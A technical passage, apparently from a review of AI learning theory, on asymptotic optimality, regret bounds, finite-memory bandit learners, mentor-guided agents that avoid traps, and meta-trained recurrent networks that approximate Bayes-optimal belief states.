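The same is true of any policy with finitely many internal states, even one that makes random choices. On the two-armed gambling machine, each arm can either pay or not pay on any pull, whichever arm is better. Any group of internal states that the policy can settle into when the left arm is better, it can therefore also settle into when the right arm is better. If it always pulls left in that group, it fails when the right arm is better. If it sometimes pulls right, it keeps doing so at a steady rate and fails when the left arm is better. An asymptotically optimal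 policy therefore needs memory that can grow without limit, even for a class of two environments, although the tally rule shows that a single integer can be enough.

Until recently, all the established optimal agents for general environments had explicit world models. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe AIQI, an agent without one. It performs Bayesian inference over predictors of its own *return*, the total discounted reward over the next H steps. Each predictor takes the history and a candidate action and gives probabilities for the return. AIQI picks an action at random with a small fixed probability τ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return. It doesn't simulate the environment or plan ahead.

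Kim and Lee prove that AIQI satisfies a slightly relaxed version of strong optimality, in which the gap eventually stays within ε, with ε as small as desired. The proof assumes that the predictors AIQI considers include the correct one. This assumption is partly circular, because the correct prediction depends on how AIQI itself will behave. Kim and Lee show that the assumption can hold if the agent has access to a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that no ordinary computer could replace.

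AIQI is strong evidence that near-optimality in the limit doesn't require a separate planner or a component that predicts observations. It is weaker evidence that no world model is needed at all, because the theorem doesn't restrict what a predictor computes internally. In a complicated environment, an accurate predictor might have to compute an action's consequences before it can estimate the return.

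### Any opening will do

Asymptotic optimality doesn't require an agent to act well by any particular time. Under geometric discounting, an agent can act arbitrarily for a trillion steps, then run an asymptotically optimal learner as if it were at step 1, and still meet the criterion. If the environment is computable, what remains of it after those steps is also computable, so the learner's guarantee applies and the gap still goes to zero.

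If the environment allows recovery, the system eventually earns about as much per step as if it had been learning all along. If it doesn't, the system's early behavior may have ruined its prospects, but it still meets the criterion because the comparison starts from the history that actually occurred.

During the opening, a brick holding down a lever could produce the system's behavior. The program must contain the learner, but the learner need not influence any action or store any information about the environment until the opening is over. Knowing that a system is asymptotically optimal therefore does not show that it is modelling or planning at any given moment. No finite test can establish asymptotic optimality, since a system that has learned well for a trillion steps might repeat a single action from then on.

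### Curiosity and destruction

In a rich class of environments, a strongly optimal agent can never permanently stop trying anything that it could still try. Cohen and colleagues' argument can be illustrated by a robot that passes a furnace every day and could climb in. Suppose it climbs in only finitely often. Some computable environment is identical to the true one until the robot climbs in once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The robot never makes that attempt, so its history is the same in both environments. In the second environment, it could have secured a value close to 1 every day it passed the furnace, so the gap between the optimal value and its own doesn't vanish. A strongly optimal robot must therefore climb in again and again, for as long as it can.

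The argument works only if the robot isn't already getting nearly the maximum reward, since otherwise the imagined environment would offer no improvement. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the value doesn't approach 1 in the true environment, which they call the No Heaven Assumption. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent tries every computable course of action of any fixed length infinitely often in every recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

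If each attempt has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1 in 100, and its chance of surviving endless attempts is zero. So with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or becomes "incapacitated", meaning that it permanently loses any recognizable opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues grant that this word would be odd for a chess program, but argue that an agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents if the opportunities recur with a positive long-run frequency.

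The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction happens, and it could be very late because exploration may become extremely rare. The result also depends on the class including environments where climbing into a furnace leads to endless reward. Ruling these out in advance avoids the conclusion, but the resulting agent is no longer optimal in every computable environment. Allowing a small gap from optimality, as Kim and Lee do, doesn't help, because AIQI picks every action with at least some fixed probability at every step, so it tries any short sequence of actions even more persistently than Inq does.

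Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI's decision to stop exploring seems reasonable. If so, asymptotic optimality in the full class is a poor definition of competence, because under it an agent counts as incompetent for declining a test that is almost certainly harmful.

### Doing as well as a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee for an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee has beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from the mentor's actions, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward. They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero, and that in the limit Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. The proof assumes Mentee's prior includes the mentor's actual policy.

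Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 grid containing places that dispense rewards and traps that give −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and three other learners: Inq, a Thompson sampling agent, and BayesExp, which explores in bursts to gain information. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor in about 7 percent of steps. It has no general guarantee of safety, because it might still enter a trap by mistake while pursuing reward.

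If an agent matches a mentor, how much we can infer about the agent's internals depends on how competent the mentor is. A system could match the random walker in the grid by learning to imitate it, without any model of where the rewards are. Cohen and colleagues describe a stronger result that Vanessa Kosoy proved for finite environments with fully observable states. If the mentor always has some chance of taking the best action, an agent that takes only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state can keep its total regret finite. This guarantee counts losses from the first step, so an agent can't meet it by ruining its own prospects.

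## Sublinear regret: counting the cost of learning over a lifetime

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with the best that is still possible after its history. *Lifetime regret*, written Reg_T for a run of T steps, is the gap between the agent's total reward from the first step and that of the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment. Regret is *sublinear* if Reg_T / T goes to zero as T grows.

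*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the two comparisons side by side. Let s_t and a_t be the agent's states and actions, r the reward, π* a reference policy, and s*_t the states π* would reach if it ran on its own.

- Comparison from the agent's own states: E[ Σ r(s_t, π*(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t) ]
- Comparison over separate lifetimes: E[ Σ r(s*_t, π*(s*_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t) ]

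Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point per step while it runs and nothing once it is wrecked, and it crashes at step 10 of 1,000. The crash adds at most 1 point of regret under the first formula, because even a perfect driver would earn nothing in a wrecked car, but about 990 points under the second.

Sublinear regret constrains behavior only in the limit, so an agent can still take a trillion arbitrary steps at the start if the environment allows recovery. An explicit bound on the regret for a given T is a stronger premise because it also limits how long the agent can take to learn.

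### Committing too early

On the 0.7 and 0.3 gambling machine, the crude learner loses 8 points while it tries each arm 20 times. It then settles on the wrong arm with probability 0.24 percent if the left arm is better, and 0.63 percent if the right arm is better, because it goes left on a tie. Each later pull of the wrong arm costs 0.4 points, so its regret is roughly

8 + 0.001(T − 40) or 8 + 0.0025(T − 40).

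The regret is about 10 points after 1,000 pulls, but about 1,000 or 2,500 after a million. The average loss per pull never falls below a thousandth of a point, so the regret is linear. More trials reduce the slope but don't bring it to zero. A designer who knows T in advance can make the trial period longer for longer runs, but that gives a different policy for each T.

Any single policy that can commit to one arm forever has linear regret on some machine, if the machines include every pair of success probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that after some possible history it pulls left forever, whatever happens next. The same history can occur on a machine where the right arm is better, and there the policy loses a fixed amount on every later pull. A policy with sublinear regret on all these machines therefore never reaches the basis of "always left" and "always right", so it is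 a continual learning agent relative to that basis, as Abel and colleagues define the term.

UCB1, a standard algorithm for such machines, never commits. It pulls each arm once, and from then on pulls the arm with the highest value of

m + √(2 ln t / n),

where m is the arm's average payout so far, n is how often UCB1 has pulled it, and t is the total number of pulls. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks when UCB1 pulls the arm and slowly grows when it doesn't, so each arm eventually gets another try.

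The bad arm's bonus makes up the difference of 0.4 only until the arm has been pulled about 12.5 ln t times. UCB1 therefore pulls it about 170 times in the first million pulls and loses about 70 points. The proven bound on the loss, which allows for unlucky samples, is about four times as high, at 20 ln T + 2 points for this machine. Making the run a thousand times longer raises the bound by only 138 points.

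UCB1 doesn't require the success probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, as inputs. The tally rule loses only a point or two on that machine, but it depends on one arm usually succeeding and the other usually failing. If the left arm's success probability is 0.8 and the right arm's is 0.9, the results from either arm look like evidence that it is the better one as soon as the rule pulls it. The rule starts on the left arm, and in 77 percent of runs it ends up there permanently.

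### Why finitely many memory states are too few

UCB1 keeps counts that grow without limit, so it needs an unlimited number of internal states. No policy with finitely many states is asymptotically optimal on both of the machines with arms of 0.7 and 0.3, and the same argument applies to regret if the system's rules stay the same over time. Such a system eventually settles into one of its *recurrent classes*, which are groups of states that it never leaves. Switching the better arm doesn't change these classes or which of them the system can reach. If it never pulls right in a class it can reach, it loses 0.4 points on every pull there when the right arm is better. If it sometimes pulls right there, it keeps losing points at a steady rate when the left arm is better. Its regret is therefore linear on at least one of the two machines, so no such system has sublinear regret on all two-armed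 machines with success probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

The condition on the success probabilities is necessary. If one arm always succeeds and the other never does, a two-state rule that stays after a success and switches after a failure loses at most one point, because a single failure proves that the arm is bad.

On the 0.7 and 0.3 machine, the same rule pulls the wrong arm 30 percent of the time. It is the smallest version of the tally rule with a cap on the tally, so that further evidence in favor of the current arm has no effect once the tally is at its limit. Larger caps reduce the long-run loss very quickly:

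| Memory states | Share of pulls on the wrong arm | Points lost per million pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 120,000 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 5,700 |
| 20 | 0.02% | 84 |
| 40 | 0.000004% | 0.02 |

Cover and Hellman (1970), in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, studied a problem in which the two possible distributions of results are known, but not which arm has which. The learner's memory has m states, and its next state depends only on its current state, the chosen arm and the result.

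The restriction to time-invariant rules is important. Cover (1968) found in *A Note on the Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Finite Memory* that a tiny fixed memory can achieve the best possible long-run share of successes if the rule may change over time.

A clock can help a system that remembers only which arm is its favorite and whether the current test has gone well so far. At scheduled times the system tests one arm, alternating between the two, and makes that arm its favorite only if the arm yields a reward k times in a row. With k = 10, the good arm passes 2.8 percent of its tests and the bad arm 0.0006 percent, so in the long run the bad arm is the favorite only about 1/4,800 of the time. The schedule then raises k and spaces the tests further apart, slowly enough that the good arm still passes many tests at each value of k, so the share of pulls on the bad arm goes to zero.

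The clock takes the place of a growing memory, because it counts the steps and the count needs more and more digits. The system and clock together therefore have infinitely many states.

Every real computer, including its clock, has a finite number of states, so none has sublinear regret even on these two machines. A selection theorem with sublinear regret as a premise would therefore apply to no physical system. It also could not be combined with Cross's theorem about cycles, which covers only finite automata.

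A bound for a run of stated length avoids this problem, but the table shows that meeting such a bound may take little memory, since forty states fit in six bits. *A Finite Memory Automaton for Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit Problems* similarly describes an automaton that learns a low-regret strategy without perfect recall or knowledge of whether the payout probabilities change.

### Two doors

More memory doesn't help if the evidence comes too late. Suppose a visitor must go through either a left door or a right door, which then locks behind them. One door leads to 1 point per step forever, and the other leads to nothing. A policy that goes left with probability q has expected regret (1 − q)T after T steps if the left door is the good one, and qT if the right door is. These add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of the two environments.

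Every policy for these doors is nevertheless asymptotically optimal, because nothing the visitor does after the first step makes any difference.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses a similar pair of environments, with the safe and fatal actions swapped between them. She defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the agent reaches it. Even knowing one safe action doesn't solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues add a third option, waiting outside for no reward, but a visitor who waits forever loses as much as one who picks the wrong door.

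Learning can also fail without any traps. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one. The agent can switch between the states at any time, so no mistake is permanent. But it always makes the same observation and never perceives the reward, so it can't learn which action is better. Someone would have the same problem if they put a donation into one of two unmarked boxes every day, where one box goes to a charity and the other to a furnace, and never heard what happened to the money.

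The two obstacles limit which environments a premise about sublinear regret can cover. A class of environments is *learnable* if there are policies whose regret per step goes to zero in every environment of the class as the run gets longer. If a class isn't learnable, no system satisfies the premise, so nothing useful follows from the premise.

### When mistakes are recoverable

Most regret guarantees therefore assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. One common version assumes that, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Another assumes that the agent is reset to its starting state at regular intervals. Comparing policies from the states the agent itself reaches has much the same effect, because the comparison ignores past mistakes.

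An agent that can recover from its mistakes can explore and still have sublinear regret. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can undo any mistake within 100 steps. Each mistake then adds at most about 100 to the regret, however long the run is. If the number of mistakes grows like ln T, as it does for UCB1, the regret grows no faster than about 100 ln T.

The assumption is dangerous when it is false. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. She mentions spacecraft and surgery as cases where this would be unacceptable, unless a simulation reproduced every relevant detail of the real world.

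### Asking for help

In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can let an advisor choose an action and watch the result. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best attainable long-run reward, and that in every state its probability of taking a long-run optimal action is greater than some minimum ε.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes both a possible environment and how the advisor would behave in it. The agent then works as follows:

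1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis that it still considers possible. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the advisor.
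4. It updates its beliefs after every step, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

At the two doors, the advisor would go left under one hypothesis and right under the other. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates to the advisor once and goes through the good door.

The guarantee uses geometric discounting with factor γ, so the effective length of the run is 1/(1 − γ) rather than T. Total regret grows no faster than the 3/4 power of this length, and the number of delegations grows no faster than the 1/4 power. Making the run 10,000 times longer multiplies the bound on regret by 1,000 and the bound on delegations by 10.

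The agent can become much better than its advisor. On a gambling machine every pull is safe, so an advisor who pulls arms at random counts as sane. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would earn 500 points per 1,000 pulls on the 0.7 and 0.3 machine, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches 700 as the run gets longer.

The bound weakens rapidly as the number of hypotheses N increases. Even if its unspecified constant is 1, with 1,000 hypotheses it is uninformative for runs of fewer than 10¹⁸ steps, because the required length grows faster than N⁶. The policy also has to be set up for a particular discount factor, so no single policy achieves the guarantee for every discount factor.

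Plaut and colleagues do without a list of hypotheses and allow infinitely many states. Their agent measures its regret against a mentor, who need not be optimal, and the two are compared over separate lifetimes from the same starting state. The agent needs a way to carry over what the mentor did in one state to similar states. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and π^m(s) the mentor's action there. The paper assumes that

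|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′),

so copying what the mentor did in a nearby state is nearly as safe as asking again. It also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class.

The agent predicts what the mentor would do. It takes that action if the mentor has already taken it in a state close enough to the current one, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The proof first shows that the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, under any definition of catastrophe. Catastrophe can therefore include reaching states that the mentor would have avoided, so the agent's states and rewards stay close to the mentor's.

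The regret and the number of questions both grow at most roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With one dimension, the run must be 10,000 times longer for the bound on the share of steps with a question to shrink tenfold. With ten dimensions, it must be 10²² times longer. The theorem shows that learning among traps is possible with a mentor, but the guarantee takes far too long to be useful unless the relevant description of a state has very few dimensions.

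### Kosoy's case for learnability

Kosoy's wider research program, the learning-theoretic agenda, builds a theory of agents on guarantees of this kind. Sublinear regret defines "the agent learns the environment" only in terms of results, so the definition can apply to any kind of system. It is also much less arbitrary than defining a good agent as one that is Bayes-optimal under some prior.

This second advantage rests on a standard result with a short proof. Suppose a countable class of environments is learnable, and a prior gives every environment in it a positive probability. For each discount factor γ, the Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest average regret under the prior. Its average is therefore no higher than that of the policies that learn the class, so it goes to zero as γ approaches 1. An environment with prior probability w contributes w times its regret to the average, so its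 regret is at most the average divided by w. If w = 0.01 and the average regret per step is 0.0001, the regret in that environment is at most 0.01 per step. The agent therefore learns every environment in the class under any such prior, though the prior affects how fast.

The Bayesian planner that stopped testing its second action had a discount factor of 0.9. Its class of environments is learnable, since the rule that tests at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on discovers the change soon enough. A planner with the same prior and a discount factor γ closer to 1 therefore keeps testing for longer, and its regret per step goes to zero in each of these environments as γ approaches 1. But the planner that never left its poor routine had a prior that included a trap, and raising the discount factor alone couldn't correct its beliefs.

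However, the definition becomes trivial if the reward may depend on the agent's past actions. Kosoy notes that one can then choose a reward function that makes any given policy Bayes-optimal under any prior. For example, a reward for pulling the left lever makes the brick on that lever an optimal agent. She therefore prefers reward functions that depend only on the state of the environment, described by what the agent could observe through experiments. Using regret instead of Bayes-optimality doesn't remove the need for this restriction, because the brick has zero regret under its own reward function in every environment.

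Learnability also guarantees nothing about environments outside the chosen class. Suppose a policy pulls left as long as the payouts alternate perfectly between 1 and 0, and switches to UCB1 at the first exception. On machines with fixed success probabilities, the first phase lasts fewer than three pulls on average, so regret remains logarithmic. But if the left arm always alternates and the right arm always pays 1, the policy pulls left forever. This doesn't violate its regret bound, which covers only machines with fixed success probabilities.

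Kosoy's case is strong for environments where mistakes are recoverable and their effects are observable, because learnability there separates competent agents from those that merely do well under their own priors. Many mistakes in the physical world are irreversible, and for those the theory has to assume that the agent has either prior knowledge or someone to ask.

### Learners without a transition model

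Kosoy's delegative agent contains explicit hypotheses about the environment and a best policy for each of them. UCB1 has sublinear regret on every machine with fixed success probabilities, but stores only how often it has pulled each arm and how often each arm has succeeded. It has no model of how actions change the state of the world, and its only "search" is a comparison of two numbers. One could still call its average success rates a world model, since the success probabilities are all there is to know about such a machine.

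The difference is clearer in environments with several states. An *optimistic* version of Q-learning starts with high estimates of future reward or adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, so it favors untried actions until experience lowers their estimates. Some versions have sublinear regret in finite environments where states are observable and mistakes are recoverable, without ever predicting the next state or comparing sequences of actions.

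Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, analyze an optimistic Q-learning agent that can operate in any environment. The agent summarizes its history in an internal "agent state" and learns values for those summaries. The time it needs to approach its eventual performance depends on how complex its summaries are and how long it takes to evaluate the best policy it can represent, but not on how complex the environment is. A simple agent can therefore be competent in an environment far too complex for it to model. However, it has a permanent loss per step, at most proportional to the distortion that the summaries introduce, so its regret is sublinear only if there is no distortion.

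The values that Q-learning stores generally don't determine the environment's dynamics. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, its table has 100 entries, one for each action in each state, while the dynamics have 2,000 transition probabilities. Suppose a corridor leads to one of two rooms that are equally close to the exit. The value of taking the corridor is the same whichever room it leads to, so nobody could tell which one it is from the finished table. The varied goals of Richens and colleagues would include reaching each particular room, so an agent would need this information to achieve them. An agent that is uncertain about its environment doesn't need it if it has only one goal and both rooms serve that goal equally well.

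Plaut and colleagues' agent needs even less, because it never has to observe a reward. It remembers the mentor's actions in different states, predicts what the mentor would do, and asks for help when the nearest relevant example is too far away. It can avoid traps without predicting what lies inside them or representing why they are bad, because the mentor's choices reflect the consequences of entering them. The distance measure determines where the agent can safely copy those choices.

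## Recurrent networks trained to be Bayes-optimal learners

People designed the tally rule, UCB1 and Kosoy's delegative agent by hand. *Meta-learning* produces a learner through training instead. The system is typically a recurrent network, and training repeats these steps:

1. Reset the network's internal state to a fixed starting value.
2. Draw a task at random from a fixed distribution, without telling the network which one it is.
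3. Let the network predict or act through a whole episode, carrying its internal state from step to step.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score for the episode.

After training, the weights stay the same, so any improvement during an episode is in-context adaptation.

### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this procedure should produce a Bayesian learner. The simplest case is prediction. Let θ be the hidden task, P(θ) the probability of drawing it, and x a whole sequence of observations. Multiplying the network's predictions for each observation in turn gives the probability π(x) that it assigns to the sequence. Its *log loss* is −log π(x), which is large when something happens that the network considered unlikely. The expected loss over all tasks and sequences is

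Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) [−log π(x)] = −Σ_x P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ).

The task disappears from the right-hand side because the loss depends only on the sequence and the predictions. What remains is the mixture P(x), which is how often each sequence occurs when all the tasks are pooled. As Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, write it, the excess over the lowest possible loss is

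Σ_x P(x) log [P(x) / π(x)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and π. It is never negative, and it is zero only if π = P. The best predictor is therefore the mixture itself, and its prediction for the next observation is

π(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past).

The Bayes-optimal prediction is the average of the predictions under each task, weighted by how probable each task is given the evidence so far. The network can learn to make this prediction without having Bayes' rule programmed into it. Among training episodes that begin the same way, each task occurs about as often as Bayes' rule implies, and the network lowers its loss by matching those frequencies.

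If the network is instead trained to maximize reward, the best attainable policy is the one with the highest expected return under P(θ), which is Bayes-optimal by definition. In both cases, the argument identifies the optimum but does not show that training reaches it. According to the 2023 paper *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, reaching it requires a sufficiently expressive network and a training procedure that can find the global optimum.

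### A million sequences and 21 counts

Suppose each episode uses a new coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n heads in t tosses, the Bayesian prediction for heads is (n + 1)/(t + 2). After three heads and one tail, the prediction is 4/6. A network that predicted the share of heads so far, 3/4, would have an expected loss of 0.654 on the next toss, compared with 0.637 for the Bayesian prediction.

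Over an episode of 20 tosses, a network that always predicts 1/2 has a total loss of 13.9. The Bayesian predictor averages 11.1, and a predictor given the coin's bias averages 10.0.

The network needs some memory to reach 11.1, but very little. It only has to track the number of heads, just as the visitor who watched 20 button presses only had to note how often the light came on. There are 21 possible counts for all 1,048,576 sequences. Across all the points in the episode where the network has to predict, there are 1,048,575 possible histories but only 210 combinations of head and tail counts, so eight bits are enough to store the current one.

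Requiring both low loss and a small network favors a rule that treats histories with the same counts alike. A network with about 10,000 weights can't store a million unrelated predictions, which rules out a table with a row for every history. A small network could always predict 1/2, but it wouldn't achieve low loss.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small network of this kind, with 20 LSTM cells (long short-term memory, a common recurrent design), on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. Its memory states, plotted along the two directions in which they varied most, formed a lattice much like that of an ideal counter, where heads–tails and tails–heads lead to the same state. Even the rarest of the 1,024 possible sequences would have occurred about 36 times in training, so the data would have allowed memorization. The loss doesn't require the smallest possible memory, and Ortega and colleagues note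 that training often doesn't produce it.

### One fixed policy for a mixture of tasks

With its weights frozen, the trained network is a fixed policy even in the ordinary sense. If drawing the task is treated as the hidden first step of one larger environment, training searches for the best policy in that environment, and having such a policy is fixed-policy competence. But if the tasks require different behavior, that policy has to identify the current task, so the same network also has adaptive competence.

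The two premises therefore differ here only in their standard of comparison. The Bayesian coin predictor has zero regret when the whole mixture is treated as one environment. Its regret is about 1.1 over 20 tosses when it is compared with a predictor that is told the coin's bias.

The qualification about different behavior matters because the best policy for a mixture of tasks can be non-adaptive. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) shows that this can happen either because the optimal behavior varies little between tasks or because learning takes too long for the agent's lifetime. For example, suppose one arm of a gambling machine always pays 1/2, while the other pays 1 every time on a tenth of machines and nothing on the rest. A single pull of the uncertain arm reveals which kind of machine it is. Testing that arm first earns 3.95 on average in an episode of 8 pulls, compared with 4 from the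 safe arm. In an episode of 20 pulls, testing earns 10.55 on average, compared with 10 from the safe arm.

A brick on the safe lever is therefore Bayes-optimal for the short episodes, even though the tasks differ and the policy isn't told which one it faces. The same paper reports that meta-trained networks reproduce this effect and can learn *not* to learn. So Bayes-optimality is evidence of memory only if the task mixture and episode length make learning worthwhile.

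### Comparing trained networks with exact solutions

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 kinds of task for which the Bayesian solution could be computed. Ten were prediction tasks, with observations such as coin tosses, draws from three categories, or continuous quantities. The other four used two-armed gambling machines. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and each kind of task had ten training runs.

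Each network had an LSTM layer between two ordinary layers, with a memory of 64 numbers for the prediction tasks and 512 for the gambling machines. Mikulik and colleagues compared behavior on the prediction tasks by summing the divergence between the network's predictions and the Bayesian learner's over each episode. On the gambling machines they compared rewards, because several different policies can be optimal. The trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayesian learners. In illustrative runs they still matched for 30 steps, although training episodes had lasted only 20. Networks that saw only a short window of recent steps did much worse.

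Mikulik and colleagues then compared internal states, using the idea of *simulation* from computer science. One machine simulates another if some map translates the second machine's states into the first machine's states, so that the two stay in step on the same inputs and give the same outputs. The experiment tested for approximate simulation as follows:

1. Give the network and the Bayesian learner the same inputs, and record the internal states of both.
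2. Reduce the network's state to its two to four main directions of variation, which covered between 88 and 97 percent of the variation in trained networks.
3. Train a separate small network on 500 episodes to translate one system's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new episodes, measure the error in the translated states and the difference between the outputs that the original and translated states produce.

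Translating the network's states into Bayesian ones gave low errors for both states and outputs, but translating Bayesian states into network states sometimes gave noticeably wrong outputs.

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. Heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads give the same counts, and so the same Bayesian state, but may put the network in different states. If they do, no function can map that Bayesian state to both network states.

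The NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer recommended accepting *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, but doubted that exactly solvable tasks resemble "problems of real significance". Using such tasks limits how far the result generalizes, but they are necessary for comparing the trained agents with an exact solution.

### What matching states establish

The successful direction adds less to the behavioral comparison than it seems to. Suppose a network stored every toss in order and calculated the correct prediction from that sequence. A map could recover the Bayesian state by counting the heads in the sequence, and the outputs would agree because both systems predict correctly. The network would therefore pass this half of the test even though it stored the full sequence.

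On the gambling machines, the error in the translated states was often no lower after training than before. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights is likely to send each input history to a different state and so preserve the whole history without training. Only the outputs showed that the untrained networks weren't using this information correctly.

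Translating the Bayesian state into a network state is a better test of how a network uses its memory, because the test writes the translated state into the network and checks what the network does next. A network that kept full recordings would fail, since each count corresponds to many recordings. The trained networks' errors on this test are therefore the main evidence against full equivalence, but they may not all come from excess memory. The procedure set every dimension of variation except the main two to four to its average value, which could also have disturbed the outputs.

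*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can match any deep network perfectly if the map between them may be arbitrarily complicated. It also reports near-perfect matches in experiments, even for networks with random weights. Allowing only linear maps would prevent this but could miss real structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), for example, cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols using clearly non-linear representations.

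A match is therefore better evidence when the map is simple, works in both directions, and fails for untrained networks. Even then, it establishes only that the network carries a Bayesian summary of the evidence and uses it to produce its outputs. A world model in Altair's sense would also have to let a planner predict the results of different actions.

### Belief states and the effect of training on prediction

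Counts are no longer sufficient if the hidden situation changes during an episode. Suppose the two arms of the 0.7 and 0.3 gambling machine swap places with probability 0.1 after each pull. Starting from even odds, if the left arm pays out on the first pull but not on the second, the probability that it is now the better arm is 0.46. If the results come in the opposite order, the probability is 0.54, because recent evidence is more relevant. The learner still needs only one number, the probability that the left arm is now better. That number determines its *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far.

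With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a characteristic pattern. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that researchers have found such patterns linearly represented in the activations of both recurrent networks and transformers. A linear match is stronger evidence than one that needs a flexible map, but these networks are trained to predict sequences, not to choose actions.

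*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the two-way test to networks that act. The tasks included gambling machines whose arms change over time, a cart with a hidden goal, and the Tiger problem. In the Tiger problem, one of two doors hides a tiger (a reward of −100) and the other a treasure (+10), and the agent can listen for an unreliable clue (−1).

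The experiment compared two kinds of network. One learned only from reward. The other had a recurrent part that learned to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy that took the recurrent part's output as input and learned from reward. Both had a narrow layer between the recurrent part and the policy, so that layer alone couldn't explain any difference between them.

On most tasks, both kinds of network came close to the Bayes-optimal return, but the internal states of those with prediction training were much closer to true belief states. The difference was clearest when translating Bayesian states into network states, the direction in which the 2020 networks had done worse. When Kuo and colleagues also let the reward signal train the recurrent part, the match didn't improve.

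The results from networks trained only on reward confirm the earlier finding and make it more specific. A network can achieve near-optimal return without compact belief states, and the training that did produce them used an additional objective. A selection theorem that assumes only high return can't assume that training included this objective.

The network trained only on reward also failed to reach the optimum on two tasks. One was the hardest version of the Tiger problem, where the tiger moves and the clues are least reliable. The other was a gambling machine with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays a tenth of the good arm's number, so a payout of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the good one. Compared with knowing the good arm from the start, pulling the eleventh arm once loses 4.45 points on average, while trying the other arms one by one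 loses 18. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm first, but then didn't use the information consistently.

Kuo and colleagues think the network's poor internal states probably contributed to this failure. That is plausible, although both problems could also arise because a reward signal provides little information about what the network should remember. Either way, the argument from optimality doesn't apply to a network that hasn't reached the optimum. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using a recurrent design with separate parts for an estimate and its uncertainty.

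### Outside the training mixture

A network can be Bayes-optimal for its training mixture and adapt poorly elsewhere. For example, the ideal coin predictor stores only what its training tasks required, which is the counts of heads and tails and not their order. If a device alternates heads and tails forever, the counts stay nearly equal, so the prediction stays near 1/2 and the predictor cannot learn the pattern.

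A predictor can be wrong even when familiar tasks appear in a new mixture. Suppose each coin is equally likely to have a 0.2 or 0.8 probability of heads. After six heads and five tails, the correct prediction for heads is 0.68, because the coin is four times as likely to be a 0.8 coin as a 0.2 coin. A predictor that assumes all biases are equally likely gives 7/13, or about 0.54, because it infers that the coin is nearly fair, and the new mixture contains no such coins.

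Genewein and colleagues tested this case with LSTMs and transformers trained on coins of every bias. They left the weights unchanged and searched for a short sequence of artificial inputs that would prepare the network for the new task. Six such inputs were enough to make it optimal for a single coin with a 0.2 probability of heads. They found no sequence, even with 25 inputs, that made it optimal for the two-coin mixture, but retraining all the weights did. An ideal learner with a uniform prior couldn't be prepared for the mixture this way either, because more tosses can only concentrate its beliefs around a single bias, not produce two separate peaks.

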